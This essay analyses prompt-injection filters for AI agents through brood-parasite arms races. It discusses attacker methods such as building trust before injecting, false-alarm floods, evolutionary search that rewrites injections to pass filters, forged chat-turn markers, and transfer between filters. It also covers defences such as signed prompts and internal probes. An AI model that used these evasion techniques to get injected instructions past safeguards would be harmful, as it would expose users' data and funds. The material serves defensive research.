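An attacker's simplest method is to behave well for a while. In the earlier example, a confirmed injection raised the chance that the correspondent was a bad source to 84%. Each harmless message that follows lowers the odds by about 1%, so about 460 of them, which a script could send in an afternoon, return the owner's estimate to its level before the injection. If the threshold follows the estimate, the next injection then has a 29% chance of getting through instead of 7%.

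Cuckoos similarly gain from secrecy, and Thorogood and Davies expect selection to favour those that suppress the cues that alert hosts. But a single attacker can also easily wait for defenders to relax, which cuckoos can't do because they cannot agree to stop laying.

An attacker can also exploit someone else's good record. The phishing email that Barracuda found seemed to come from the recipient's own mailbox, so a filter that was lenient towards trusted senders would have applied its weakest screening.

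The opposite method is to cause false alarms until the operators loosen the filter. An attacker could send many harmless texts that look like injections to the filter, such as messages that quote well-known ones. Suppose that at some score almost every text is either this bait or a real injection. The threshold rule then says to reject texts with that score only if

(number of injections) × *E* > (number of baits) × *R*.

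If *E* is 100*R*, accepting is the better choice when baits outnumber injections by more than 100 to 1, even for an owner who follows the rule exactly.

The weak point in this attack is *R*, because rejecting a message that nobody wanted does the user almost no harm, so bait should hardly count as false rejections. An owner who counts alarms instead of measuring lost work may still be fooled into loosening the threshold. The bait does more damage if it is in something the user needs, such as a review on a shopping page, and the system stops the whole task at every alarm. Even then, the owner would do better to remove the review and let the rest of the page through than to loosen the threshold.

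Security staff tend to ignore or switch off rules that keep raising false alarms, a problem known as alert fatigue. Attackers have also tried to exploit floods of false alarms. In 2001 a program called Stick bombarded network intrusion detectors with traffic built to match their published rules, which could bury a real attack among the alarms. A flood can also be accidental, as with the phishing campaign that set off Microsoft's rule for invisible characters. An attacker might also flood an AI agent's filter to get its threshold loosened, but this is an inference.

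Ruiz-Raya and Soler report that as the share of parasitic eggs in a clutch rises, hosts become less likely to reject them and tolerate larger differences between eggs. A filter that judges each text by comparing it with other recent texts could fail in the same way if an attacker supplied enough of those texts.

Some parasites may interfere with recognition itself, which might be why the parasitised paper wasps that Scharf and colleagues describe made more errors of both kinds. Moving the threshold alone would increase only one kind of error, but both can increase when friend and intruder become harder to tell apart.

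An owner can use the same reasoning to diagnose a failing filter from fresh samples labelled by hand. If the threshold has not changed and only missed injections have increased, the attackers' mimicry has probably improved. If missed injections have increased and false rejections have fallen, someone has probably loosened the threshold. If both have increased, the filter itself may be damaged, for instance by poisoned training data or by text that gives it instructions, although a change in the harmless text could also add false rejections. Tightening the threshold would not repair that damage.

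Attackers can influence an owner's estimate of *p* much more easily than they can change *E*, because the harm from a fraudulent payment does not depend on the sender's past behavior. An owner can therefore let the threshold follow the agent's actions closely, but should limit how far a good record can loosen it. For example, a source could earn trust over months instead of by the number of messages it sends, and lose it after one confirmed injection.

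## Forecasting how attackers will answer a filter

A filter changes what attackers send, so a threshold that suits last month's injections may not suit next month's. Attackers gain only from injections that get past the filter, so they have reason to reuse those.

### The escalation loop

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) uses brood parasites and their hosts as an example of runaway escalation, in which each side's adaptations change which traits benefit the other.

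A filter starts the loop by rejecting the injections with the highest scores. Those that get through have lower scores, so they are closer to harmless text. Attackers copy them with small changes, which moves the average injection closer too. As the separation between injections and harmless text shrinks, the best threshold changes.

The earlier worked example shows roughly how fast this could happen. In that example, one text in a thousand carries an injection, *E* is 100*R* and the separation is 3. The best threshold then lets through 23% of injections, and their scores average 1.68 standard deviations above the harmless average. Suppose attackers copy only these surviving injections, and the copies vary as widely as the originals did. The separation then falls to 1.68 in a single round. If the owner doesn't change the threshold, the catch rate drops from 77% to 28%. The table assumes that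 the owner resets the threshold every time.

| Rounds of copying | Separation (d′) | Best line, in standard deviations above the harmless average | Injections caught | Harmless text rejected | Expected cost per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% | 35*R* |
| 1 | 1.68 | 2.21 | 30% | 1.4% | 84*R* |
| 2 | 1.19 | 2.53 | 9% | 0.6% | 97*R* |
| 3 | 1.01 | 2.78 | 4% | 0.3% | 99*R* |

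Resetting the threshold hardly helps. Most of the damage comes in the first round. The loop then slows down because the filter, now nearly useless, rejects so few injections that attackers have little reason to improve them.

A stricter filter produces better mimics. If *E* were 10,000*R*, the best line would let through only about 1% of the original injections, but their average score would be just 0.4 standard deviations above the harmless average. After one round of copying, the owner would do best to reject everything.

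Real attackers may adapt more slowly than the table shows. The table assumes that injections vary a great deal, and selection can only favour differences that already exist. If they varied half as much, only 7% would pass the same line, and the average of those that passed would be 2.05 instead of 1.68. The table also assumes that attackers get feedback on which injections passed. Their speed also depends on the length of a round. A cuckoo needs at least a year to produce its next generation, while a program can rewrite and test a text in minutes.

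The strength of selection may matter most. The table assumes every agent has the filter. If only one agent in ten had it, most successful injections would never have met it, and the average score of successful injections would be 2.97, almost the same as before. Attackers who copied whatever worked would then barely change their texts.

### Life, dinner and rare enemies

Dawkins and Krebs proposed the life–dinner principle, which holds that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. A rabbit dies if it loses a race with a fox, but the fox only misses a meal if the rabbit escapes. All else being equal, rabbits should therefore improve faster than foxes. A filter's owner resembles the rabbit, because a missed injection might expose a whole inbox, while a blocked one usually wastes only a little of the attacker's time.

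In 1982 Dawkins described an opposing pressure, the rare-enemy principle. Animals evolve little defence against an enemy they seldom meet, however dangerous it is. Every cuckoo egg has to get past a host, but about 94% of British reed warbler nests never contain a cuckoo egg.

McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both principles into one model. Each of *M* predators attacks one of *N* prey at a rate *a*, and a share *s* of the attacks succeed. Prey also die of other causes at a rate *u*, and predators at a rate *v*. A predator's risk of starving is *h*/(*as*), so it rises as hunting gets worse, and *h* measures how sensitive the predator is to failure. The total death rates are then

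*u* + *asM*/*N* for prey and *v* + *h*/(*as*) for predators.

The model treats expected lifespan, which is one divided by the death rate, as a measure of reproductive success. The strength of selection on each side is the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in *s* in that side's favour. Working this out for both sides, selection is stronger on the prey only if

*h* < (*as*)² × (*M*/*N*) × (*v*/*u*).

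The life–dinner principle depends on *h*, which is low when predators can survive many failed hunts, and the rare-enemy principle depends on *M*/*N*, which is low when prey greatly outnumber predators. Suppose there are ten prey per predator, *a*, *u* and *v* are all 1, and half of attacks succeed. Selection is then stronger on the prey only if *h* is below 0.025, meaning that starvation adds less than 5% to the predator's other risks of death. Few predators can fail at hunting with so little risk of starving, so McLean and colleagues conclude that other asymmetries easily override the life–dinner principle.

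A second model let the running speeds of both sides evolve. Attack success often settled at a stable level, which was above one half when prey were abundant enough. Selection on both sides was strongest when their speeds overlapped most, because a small improvement does little for prey that are already far too slow. Similarly, in the filter's cost table, raising the separation from 1.0 to 1.2 saves only about 2*R* per thousand items. An owner who has fallen far behind therefore needs a large improvement before the filter is worth much again.

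These models leave out the drawbacks of running faster and changes in population size, and nobody seems to have tested them on filters. But they suggest that defenders who meet attacks more often will invest more in defence. An agent that opened 10,000 random web pages a month would meet about one injection a year at the web-wide rate, so its owner would have little reason to keep retraining a filter. A company that supplied the same filter to 1,000 such owners would see about 80 injections a month, enough to justify retraining it. Pooling customers in this way reduces the rare-enemy problem, an option that hosts in nature don't have.

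Crude injections should remain common on the open web as long as many agents have no filter. Better disguises should appear first in attacks on particular companies, where the attacker cannot switch to an easier victim. This forecast is an inference too. The web survey by Khodayari and colleagues found mostly crude injections, but it searched for crude phrases and so may have missed better-disguised ones.

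### What happens when hosts learn

An owner can retrain a filter on the injections it has caught. The nearest animal equivalent is a host that becomes stricter about eggs after encountering a parasite's egg. In *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023) tested whether American robins do this and modelled how such learning affects the parasite.

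Robins in Illinois reject more than 90% of the eggs that brown-headed cowbirds lay in their nests, but only about half of model eggs painted deep blue. Researchers first put a 3D-printed egg in each nest, either beige and speckled like a cowbird's or light blue like a robin's. A day later they removed the egg if it was still there, put in a deep blue one and waited another day.

The robins had rejected 21 of 24 cowbird-like eggs and 2 of 21 robin-like ones. They then rejected the deep blue egg in 18 of 23 nests after a cowbird-like egg, but in only 9 of 20 after a robin-like one. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. As with the grey bushchats, the two foreign eggs looked too different for the robins to be simply recognizing one kind. But the experiment counted only foreign eggs, so it cannot show whether the birds also became more likely to throw out their own.

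In the model, each host lays two clutches in her life. A cowbird that finds her nest removes one egg and adds its own. The host compares the two largest eggs and may throw out the largest. Size stands for any visible feature. She has a 50% chance of throwing the egg out when the gap between the two equals her threshold, and the chance rises steeply as the gap widens. If she throws out an egg from her first clutch, even her own, her threshold for the second falls in proportion to the gap she saw.

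Offspring inherit egg size and the original threshold, but not what their mother learned. Eggs that are too far from the best size for their species are less likely to survive, which limits how closely a cowbird's egg can match a host's. Xu and colleagues ran the model for at least 1,000 generations at each strength of learning and estimated where it would settle.

In the model, stronger learning led to stricter inherited thresholds, even though a host that can learn might seem to have less need to be born strict. Experienced hosts threw out more of the large cowbird eggs, so cowbirds evolved smaller ones, and hosts then needed a stricter threshold to notice them. When cowbirds parasitised 20% of nests, stronger learning also produced better mimicry, up to a point. Host eggs shrank too, which moved them away from the cowbirds' eggs, but not fast enough to prevent this.

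When learning was very strong, cowbird eggs became smaller than the hosts' own. This worsened the match again, and hosts threw out more of their own eggs, so their inherited thresholds relaxed. The same overshoot occurred at any strength of learning when cowbirds parasitised at least 60% of nests. The overshoot depends on the hosts' one-sided rule, which penalises large cowbird eggs but never small ones. The researchers expect that real hosts might change the rule in response, in which case mimicry could alternately improve and worsen.

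If filters follow the same pattern, regular retraining will make a filter stricter, but it will also make the injections that reach it harder to distinguish from harmless text. Its owner should therefore not expect the catch rate to keep rising with each retraining. A filter that learns from its own unchecked alarms will also grow stricter after false alarms, as the host does after rejecting her own egg. If a filter looks for only one kind of suspicious feature, injections may come to show less of it than ordinary text does, so text with an unusually low score could deserve a second look. The model supports these predictions for cowbirds, but applying them to filters remains an inference.

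Hosts can keep pace with their mimics. *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* describes the cuckoo finch and its host, the tawny-flanked prinia. Over 50 years the finches' eggs evolved towards the prinias' eggs, but the prinias' eggs evolved away, and the match did not detectably improve. An owner who controls the harmless text could likewise change how it looks.

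### An evolutionary search for injections

Researchers have run several tests on AI systems of the first step of the loop, in which attackers respond to a fixed filter. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that revises injections against a defended agent, and describes it as "in effect, an evolutionary search". The program starts with a few existing injections and scores each by the number of user tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A language model reads the ranked list, analyzes why some injections did better, and writes a new one. The program tests the new injection, adds it to the list and repeats the process, six times by default.

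The ranked list serves as the population and the number of successes as fitness. The language model chooses changes for a reason, whereas mutations are random. The program receives information only about successes, not about which defence the agent has. A real attacker might get the same information by checking whether a payment has arrived.

The table compares one fixed, hand-written attack with the program's revised injections, on agents running GPT-4o-mini. AgentDyn is a second benchmark, with more open-ended tasks.

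| Filter | AgentDojo, static attack success | AgentDojo, adaptive attack success | AgentDyn, static attack success | AgentDyn, adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 6.6% | 14.8% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 8.2% | 19.1% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 21.4% | 36.6% |

On AgentDojo, PIGuard stopped every static attack but let more than a quarter of adaptive attacks succeed. A test with the static attack alone would have ranked it first of the three, but ProtectAI did better under adaptive attack. PIGuard still gave some protection, since the revised injections succeeded 52.4% of the time against the same agent with no defence. However, PIGuard and ProtectAI each reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half.

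GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and easy to hijack. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded only 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.2% on the stronger DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The size of the rise therefore depends on the agent as well as the filter, because an injection has to pass the filter and then get the agent to follow it.

More rounds helped the attacker only slightly. Against PIGuard, success was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. This fits the escalation table, where most of the damage comes early, although the program also had a head start from existing attacks. A filter is therefore likely to lose a good part of its measured protection soon after someone starts trying to evade it.

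How often attacks succeeded also depended on what the user had asked for. When the request stated exactly what to do, attacks on the agent with PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time. When the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as every item on a to-do list, attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but the theory would predict the same pattern. If harmless documents are full of instructions for the agent, an injection needs fewer changes to look like a harmless instruction.

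People can do the same work by hand. In *CoDeL* (2026), Yang, Ou and colleagues rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks to be less conspicuous without changing the attackers' goals. Against PIGuard, the number that succeeded rose from 7 to 16. Nasr and colleagues (2025) overcame twelve published defences, using attackers with full knowledge of each defence.

### When the defence adapts too

All of these attackers faced a defence that did not change. Yang and colleagues instead trained the defence in rounds, using the agent's own model rather than a separate filter. In each round, a search program looked for attacks that still worked on the current model, favouring those that take effect late, and the model then trained on these failures. On three benchmarks, this training cut the attackers' success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%.

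A model could score well in such training by refusing everything, as an overly strict host does. To prevent this, the researchers also reward the model for making progress on the user's task, penalise wasted steps, and reserve a quarter of the training prompts for harmless text.

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to a filter for web agents. An attacking model has access to a record of what has worked and to the filter's reasoning. A third model discards attacks that are unrealistic or no longer harmful, and the filter trains on the remaining attacks that got past it. The researchers report that the finished filter resists adaptive attacks, including on kinds of website it wasn't trained on, and rejects few harmless pages.

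These results suggest that training a defence against an attacker that adapts can improve it. But in each case the defence's own designers built that attacker. A real attacker may look for weaknesses that theirs never tried, so the defence will probably perform worse in use than these results indicate.

A defence can also adapt badly. *PRETEXT* (Kaiser and Dhar, 2026) tests scanners for agent skills, which are packages of instructions that users add to an agent. It reports attack success rates of up to 97% against a frozen scanner and up to 77% against one that learned, but the learning scanner's false rejection rate reached 62%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from a stricter threshold rather than a better ability to tell malicious skills from harmless ones.

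None of this tests the full prediction from the robins, that a learning defence makes its opponents better mimics. To test it, someone could run the injections from the last round of training against the filter from the first round, and against a new filter that had no part in the training. If they passed more often than the early injections did, the attackers would have improved in general, not just against the filter they trained with. Nobody seems to have made that comparison for a filter.

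*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence on who gains when both sides improve. It simulates AI agents that pose as victims to get scammers to reveal their bank accounts, so the defender is the mimic and the scammer has to tell real victims from false ones. At the starting settings, scammers reveal an account in 22.9% of conversations with a baiting agent. If only the scammer's detection improves, to the middle of its scale, the rate drops to 11.7%. If only the agent's mimicry improves, to three-quarters of its scale, the rate rises to 51.8%. When both reach those levels, the rate is 36.7%.

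Satyam and colleagues call this last case equal-pace improvement and conclude that the race favours the defender, which is the mimic in their model. With filters the attacker is the mimic, so the same result would favour the attacker. But mimicry is ahead of detection at every later step along their equal-pace path, and improving mimicry by a quarter of its scale may not take the same effort as improving detection by a quarter of its own. The model also assumes that perfect mimicry leaves nothing to detect, which gives the mimic an advantage from the start. It shows that good mimicry can make better detection almost worthless, but not that mimicry is easier to improve than detection.

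In the same model, mimics succeed less often as they become more common. When 5% of a scammer's contacts are baiting agents, 39.4% of those agents obtain an account. When 80% are, the scammer grows so suspicious that only 3.5% do. Injections could become less effective in the same way, because a disguise that spreads raises the base rate of injections and justifies a stricter filter. An attacker who wants a disguise to keep working therefore has reason to use it sparingly.

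### Speed and feedback

Attackers usually move first, so the harm they do depends partly on how quickly the owner responds. Suppose a new disguise appears every 30 days and cuts the separation from 3 to 1.68, and that retraining restores it completely. The expected loss per thousand items is 35*R* while the filter is up to date and 84*R* while it is behind. The average is about 40*R* if retraining takes three days and about 60*R* if it takes 15. If retraining takes longer than 30 days, the filter never catches up.

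Training may be the quickest part of updating a filter. Before it, someone has to notice the new injections and label them. Afterwards, the owner has to check that the new filter does not reject more harmless text, which can take thousands of examples, and choose a new threshold. The filter by Cao and colleagues trained on about 91,000 harmless samples and 87,000 malicious ones. A threshold that suits that nearly even mix is too strict for an agent that meets one injection in a thousand texts, unless a successful injection does around 1,000 times as much harm as a false rejection.

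The owner can also try to slow attackers by giving them less information, but hiding the filter's scores did not help in the one test that Ma and colleagues ran. When they gave the attacking program each injection's PIGuard score and the reason it had failed, attack success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The program had begun to write injections that passed the filter easily but no longer persuaded the agent.

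Cowbirds in the model by Xu and colleagues face a similar conflict, because an egg that matches the host's may not survive if it is too far from the best size for a cowbird egg. The baiting agents face one too. When scammers cannot recognize the signs of baiting, agents that press for account details get them more than twice as often as cautious agents, but a slight improvement in detection almost eliminates this advantage. Better disguise can therefore make an injection less effective, which gives the owner some protection that the escalation table leaves out.

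Publishing the scores because of one experiment would be unwise, though. A more capable attacker could probably use them and still pursue its goal, and the attackers in the work by Nasr and colleagues did well with full knowledge of the defences. Information about outcomes may also be more useful to an attacker than scores. When the program received a list of the individual user tasks an injection had hijacked, instead of only the total, its success in the travel tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7%.

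An owner can't hide every outcome, since a thief will know whether the money arrived. But the owner can avoid revealing failures, for example by keeping the agent from telling senders that a filter blocked their message. An attacker who hears nothing cannot easily tell whether the filter caught the injection, the agent ignored it or nobody opened the email. This advice is an inference from how the attacker's search works, and nobody seems to have measured how much silence slows attackers.

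Keeping the filter itself private probably matters more. Anyone can download PIGuard and test injections against a copy without its users knowing. With a private filter, the attacker has to practise on the real agent, and each attempt may leave evidence. Even a filter that catches only 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. The owner benefits only if someone reviews the alarms, and in the second row of the escalation table there are about 45 false alarms for every real one.

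Before releasing a filter, its owner can use a program like AutoDojo to attack it, retrain it on whatever gets through and repeat the process. Attackers then have to start from a later round of the arms race. A host such as a warbler has no such advantage, because it cannot practise on cuckoo eggs that do not exist yet. How long the owner's lead lasts depends on whether real attackers try the same kinds of injections as the program, so the owner should vary the program's starting injections and keep adding those that reviewers find in real use.

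## Choosing features that attackers cannot copy

Retraining a filter partly restores its ability to tell attacks from legitimate inputs, but attackers can then copy whatever the new filter accepts. An owner may do better to check for a feature that attackers cannot copy, or can copy only with difficulty. Some hosts rely on such features, and a few seem to have got rid of their parasites that way.

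### Five kinds of arms race

*Cuckoos versus hosts in insects and birds* (2011), by Rebecca Kilner and Naomi Langmore, compares birds that raise cuckoos with social insects that raise other species' young, and finds the same five kinds of arms race in both groups. In the table below, a signature is a feature that a defender uses to recognise its own, such as an egg pattern or a colony odour.

| Parasite's method | Host's answer | Who tends to win | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
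|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Stronger defences | Host can win | Breaking into a trusted account |
| Furtiveness | Exposing the parasite | Parasite | Planting text where no person will see it |
| Copying one host's signature | Signatures that differ between individuals | Host can win | Imitating one company's records |
| Copying several hosts' signatures | Signatures that only a specialist can copy | Host can win | Using one disguise against many agents |
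| Crypsis | Simpler signatures, against which the parasite stands out | Parasite | False facts with no command |

Kilner and Langmore discuss only animals, so the last column is an inference. They say a host loses when the parasite usually gets past its defences and into the nest. A common cuckoo spends less than ten seconds at a nest, so a host that relies on catching it must be there at the right moment. Crypsis means escaping notice by giving the discriminator nothing to detect, whereas mimicry means copying a signature.

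This pattern comes from a review of known cases, which may undercount hosts that win. A host that has beaten its parasite has no foreign eggs in its nests, so biologists may never identify it as a host.

### Why varied eggs help

A female host gains if the eggs in her clutch all look alike, because a foreign egg then stands out. She also gains if her eggs differ from her neighbours'. A cuckoo egg that matches theirs then won't match hers, so a mimic has no single pattern to copy.

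Liang, Yang and Takasu modelled a small Asian bird with this defence in *How can distinct egg polymorphism be maintained in the rufescent prinia* (2017). Each clutch contains one of four types of egg: white or blue, with or without spots. In their main example, a host accepts 80% of cuckoo eggs of her own type, 10% of those that differ in either colour or spotting, and 1% of those that differ in both. If every host laid the same type, a cuckoo that matched it would succeed 80% of the time. If the four types are equally common and the cuckoo chooses nests at random, its success rate falls to about 25%, even though the hosts are no better at recognising eggs.

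Cuckoos whose eggs match a common host type do well, so hosts with rare types have an advantage. In the model, the mix of types therefore cycles unless mutation produces all four types fast enough to keep them equally common. For an owner, this suggests that a signature protects best while few others use it.

The plaintive cuckoo, which parasitises this prinia, is known to lay only spotted eggs. The model predicts that if the cuckoo could never lay plain ones, prinias with spotted eggs would die out, and the cuckoo would then succeed only about 5% of the time. So a feature that the mimic can't produce protects hosts much better than variety alone. But Liang and colleagues expect plain cuckoo eggs to spread if a mutation ever produces them.

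*How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* compares two defences of host birds, laying varied eggs and discriminating carefully between eggs. For the study, Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens worked in Zambia with three warbler species, two of which are hosts of the cuckoo finch. They put an egg from another nest of the same species into each of 221 nests, recorded which eggs the birds rejected, and measured how different the eggs would look to a bird. They then estimated how often each host would reject real cuckoo finch eggs.

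| Species | Average difference between females' eggs | Difference at which birds began to reject | Estimated rejection of real parasite eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 0.65 | 0.47 | 49% |
| Rattling cisticola | 0.46 | 0.37 | not parasitised there |
| Red-faced cisticola | 0.38 | 0.28 | 52% |

The tawny-flanked prinia has the most varied eggs and tolerates the largest differences, while the red-faced cisticola is the strictest and has the least varied eggs. Both would reject about half of the parasitic cuckoo finch's eggs. Similarly, distinctive trusted text with a crude check might protect an agent as well as a much better filter. The evidence for the birds is limited, though, because the estimate for the red-faced cisticola used only seven real cuckoo finch eggs, and the measured features explained only about a quarter of the two hosts' decisions.

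An egg's features also vary almost independently of one another. Background colour, for instance, hardly predicts the size of the markings, so a mimic has to match several features separately.

Like strictness, variety has drawbacks. Unusual eggs may be easier for predators to see or may overheat in the sun. After people introduced village weavers to places without the cuckoo that lays eggs in their nests, the weavers' eggs became less varied.

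The rattling cisticola rejects foreign eggs, although none of 211 breeding records from the study site includes a cuckoo finch in its nest. Spottiswoode and Stevens think it is probably a former host that won its arms race with the cuckoo finch, perhaps because it used both defences.

### Signatures that are hard to acquire

A host can also win with a signature that a parasite could match only by becoming less suited to its other hosts. Egg size may work this way for the yellow-browed leaf warbler, a tiny Asian songbird. In experiments Karen Marchetti published in 2000, the warbler rejected eggs that were too large compared with its own. A cuckoo would have to lay unusually small eggs to pass, which could make them a worse match for larger hosts. Cuckoos do not seem to lay in this warbler's nests now, so it may have escaped them, although nobody observed the escape.

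Many ant parasites pick up a colony's odour through contact with its workers, but some ants have odours that are hard to acquire. If the odour includes compounds that don't transfer easily, the parasite has to make them itself, and making one host's odour leaves it poorly disguised among other hosts.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a filter that does 10% better on a fixed benchmark is usually no harder for an adapting attacker to evade. The defences that last tend to use properties that attackers can't easily change, such as where a text came from or whether different models disagree about it.

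### What an attack has to earn

"Cheaply" can be made exact. Suppose an attacker spends *K* to find a disguise that works against one filter, after which copies cost almost nothing. Agents behind that filter read *N* of the attacker's texts. A share *q* of these texts passes the filter and succeeds, and each success earns the attacker *G*. The expected income is *N* × *q* × *G*, so the attack pays when

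*N q G* > *K*.

If *N* is 10,000, *q* is 1%, *G* is $50 and *K* is $2,000, the attack earns $5,000, for a profit of $3,000. Suppose the same agents are instead divided equally among ten filters, and a disguise that works against one is useless against the rest. Each search still costs $2,000, but it reaches only 1,000 texts and earns $500. Attacking is no longer worthwhile, even though none of the ten filters is better than the original.

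This result depends on several assumptions, which the table varies one at a time.

| Arrangement | Income from one search | Cost of the search | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | $5,000 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Ten equal filters | $500 | $2,000 | No |
| Ten filters, one of which screens half the texts | $2,500 from the largest | $2,000 | Yes |
| Ten equal filters, $500 per success | $5,000 | $2,000 | Yes |
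| Ten equal filters, cheaper search | $500 | $200 | Yes |
| Ten equal filters, disguise half as successful against the other nine | $2,750 | $2,000 | Yes |

Variety therefore deters mass attackers seeking small sums more than it deters an attacker who wants one company's data. Programs such as AutoDojo, by Ma and colleagues, will probably make searching easier, which would make variety less useful. Variety also conflicts with pooling customers behind one filter. Pooling makes frequent retraining worthwhile, but it also gives attackers a very large *N*.

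The last row of the table concerns transfer. Let *m* be the number of equal filters, and let *r* be a disguise's success against each of the other filters, as a share of its success against the one it was made for. One search then pays when

(*N*/*m*) *q G* × [1 + (*m* − 1) *r*] > *K*.

With ten filters and the original figures, this happens once *r* is above one third.

### Do injections transfer between filters?

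In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three filters on the same 150 injections. Each injection came at the end of an email or table and told the model to change the form of its answer, for example by translating it or putting it in code. Biswas had set each filter to reject 1% of a collection of harmless prompts. ProtectAI v2 and the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 each missed 104 of the injections, and the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 145.

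These totals show that many injections transfer. The filters caught 46, 46 and 5, so together they caught at most 97, and at least 53 injections passed all three. Of the 104 that ProtectAI missed, at least 58 (56%) also passed the larger Prompt Guard, well above the one third needed to make the attack worthwhile in the example.

A high transfer rate does not prove that two filters share a weakness. A filter that misses 69% of all injections should miss about 69% of those that passed another filter, even if the two filters' errors are unrelated. Variety therefore helps only if each filter is fairly good by itself.

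However, these three seem to share a weakness. When Biswas placed harmless-sounding instructions inside ordinary documents, the filters' average scores were 0.07 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The filters responded mainly to harmful wording, or did worse once a document surrounded the instruction. A language model acting as a judge also missed about 80% of the answer-changing injections. These attacks would do little harm, and nobody had designed them to pass a particular filter. An injection tuned to one filter's quirks might transfer less well to others.

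The contrast between Prismor and Sheltron in Liu's tests suggests that other filters overlap less. But nearly all of them missed most injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task.

Attacks also transfer between the models that agents run on, though this doesn't test whether they get past a filter. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections that hijacked an agent running on GPT-5 also hijacked agents running on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1. An attacker could therefore practise on the hardest model and expect successful injections to work on easier ones. If filters behave the same way, attackers would naturally practise on the best filter in a varied set.

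Software engineers have long used variety to make attacks harder. They can produce many versions of one program that differ in details such as memory layout, so that an attack tuned to one version fails on the others. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) gives reasons why few organisations do this. The versions have to change faster than attackers adapt, the work needs rare expertise, and balancing security against speed and compatibility is hard. AI agents might do some of this work, but the owner of ten filters would still have to measure the false rejections of each.

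Using filters from different companies protects agents less well than varied eggs protect prinias. An egg that matches one female's clutch is a poor match for another's, but text that passes one filter as ordinary correspondence will probably pass the others too. To copy the prinia's defence more closely, each owner would have to make its own trusted text distinctive.

### Secret marks and signed text

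An owner can add a secret mark to trusted text, such as the user's request. The system then treats everything without the mark as information and never as instructions, so nobody has to recognise an injection, however well disguised.

*A2AS* (2025) describes one design, in which software computes a short code from each trusted prompt and the details of the request, attaches the code, and checks it before the model reads the prompt. In its example, the code has eight characters, each with 16 possible values. If the calculation includes a secret key, an attacker must guess among about 4.3 billion codes, and a code stolen from one request will not work for the next.

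*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) instead randomly varies the separators that set instructions apart from other input, which adds about 0.06 milliseconds per request. The separators are consistent within a request but differ between requests, much as eggs match within a clutch but differ between females. Software can also change its separators at will, which a prinia can't do with the markings on her eggs.

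A signature that everyone shares gives much less protection. Chat models use reserved markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. These markers are public in an open model, so an attacker can use them to forge a turn that appears to come from someone the model trusts. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) removes the reserved identifier that makes the forgery possible. In its tests, an instruction to treat the input as data stopped plain injections on some models, but not forged turns. Removing the identifier stopped the forged turns on those models.

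A mark that nobody can forge is useless if the model ignores it. *LTBD* (2026) warns that separating instructions from data does not by itself make a model respect the boundary. It trains the boundary markers, two for trusted text and two for untrusted text, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) goes further and builds each text's origin into the model's architecture. In both cases the model learns to respect the boundary, so an owner still has to test how reliably it does.

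A filter can also use a text's origin, and Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text. When Liu labelled harmless τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false rejection rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. The correct label did not consistently improve Sheltron's detection of injections. At a threshold that rejected 1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, Sheltron caught 20% of injections with the correct label and 30% with "other".

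Digital signatures extend the idea to text that passes between several agents. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) signs separate parts of a prompt. In *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026), each signed prompt also carries a policy and a link to the prompt it came from. An agent that writes a new prompt from an old one can add restrictions but cannot relax existing ones. For example, if the user's prompt forbids access to passwords, so does every prompt derived from it.

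A valid signature shows who approved a text, but the text can still be harmful. *HDP* (2026) proposes signed records of who authorised an agent's actions, and acknowledges that they do not stop injection at the level of meaning. Similarly, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) notes that an attacker who plants text in a trusted source can avoid the restrictions on untrusted text. If an employee pastes a stranger's paragraph into a report and signs it, any injection in the paragraph carries a genuine signature, much as a parasite that has rubbed against an ant colony's workers carries the colony's genuine odour. An owner should therefore sign only instructions that someone has written or checked, and avoid signing whole documents automatically.

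### Signals inside the model

An owner who runs the model can also look for signs of an injection in its internal calculations. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, and a simple classifier called a linear probe can be trained on them to detect injections. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic uses such probes to screen tool outputs in many of its products. An attacker who controls the text doesn't directly control these numbers, and an injection has to affect the model in some way to succeed.

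In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI compared five internal signals on two open models. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts for each model, and separated the attacks that the model had followed from those it had not. The table shows how often two of the signals scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing would give 50%.

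| Signal | Qwen, attack succeeded | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack succeeded | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 64% | 90% | 82% | 98% |
| Attention Tracker | 95% | 69% | 89% | 64% |

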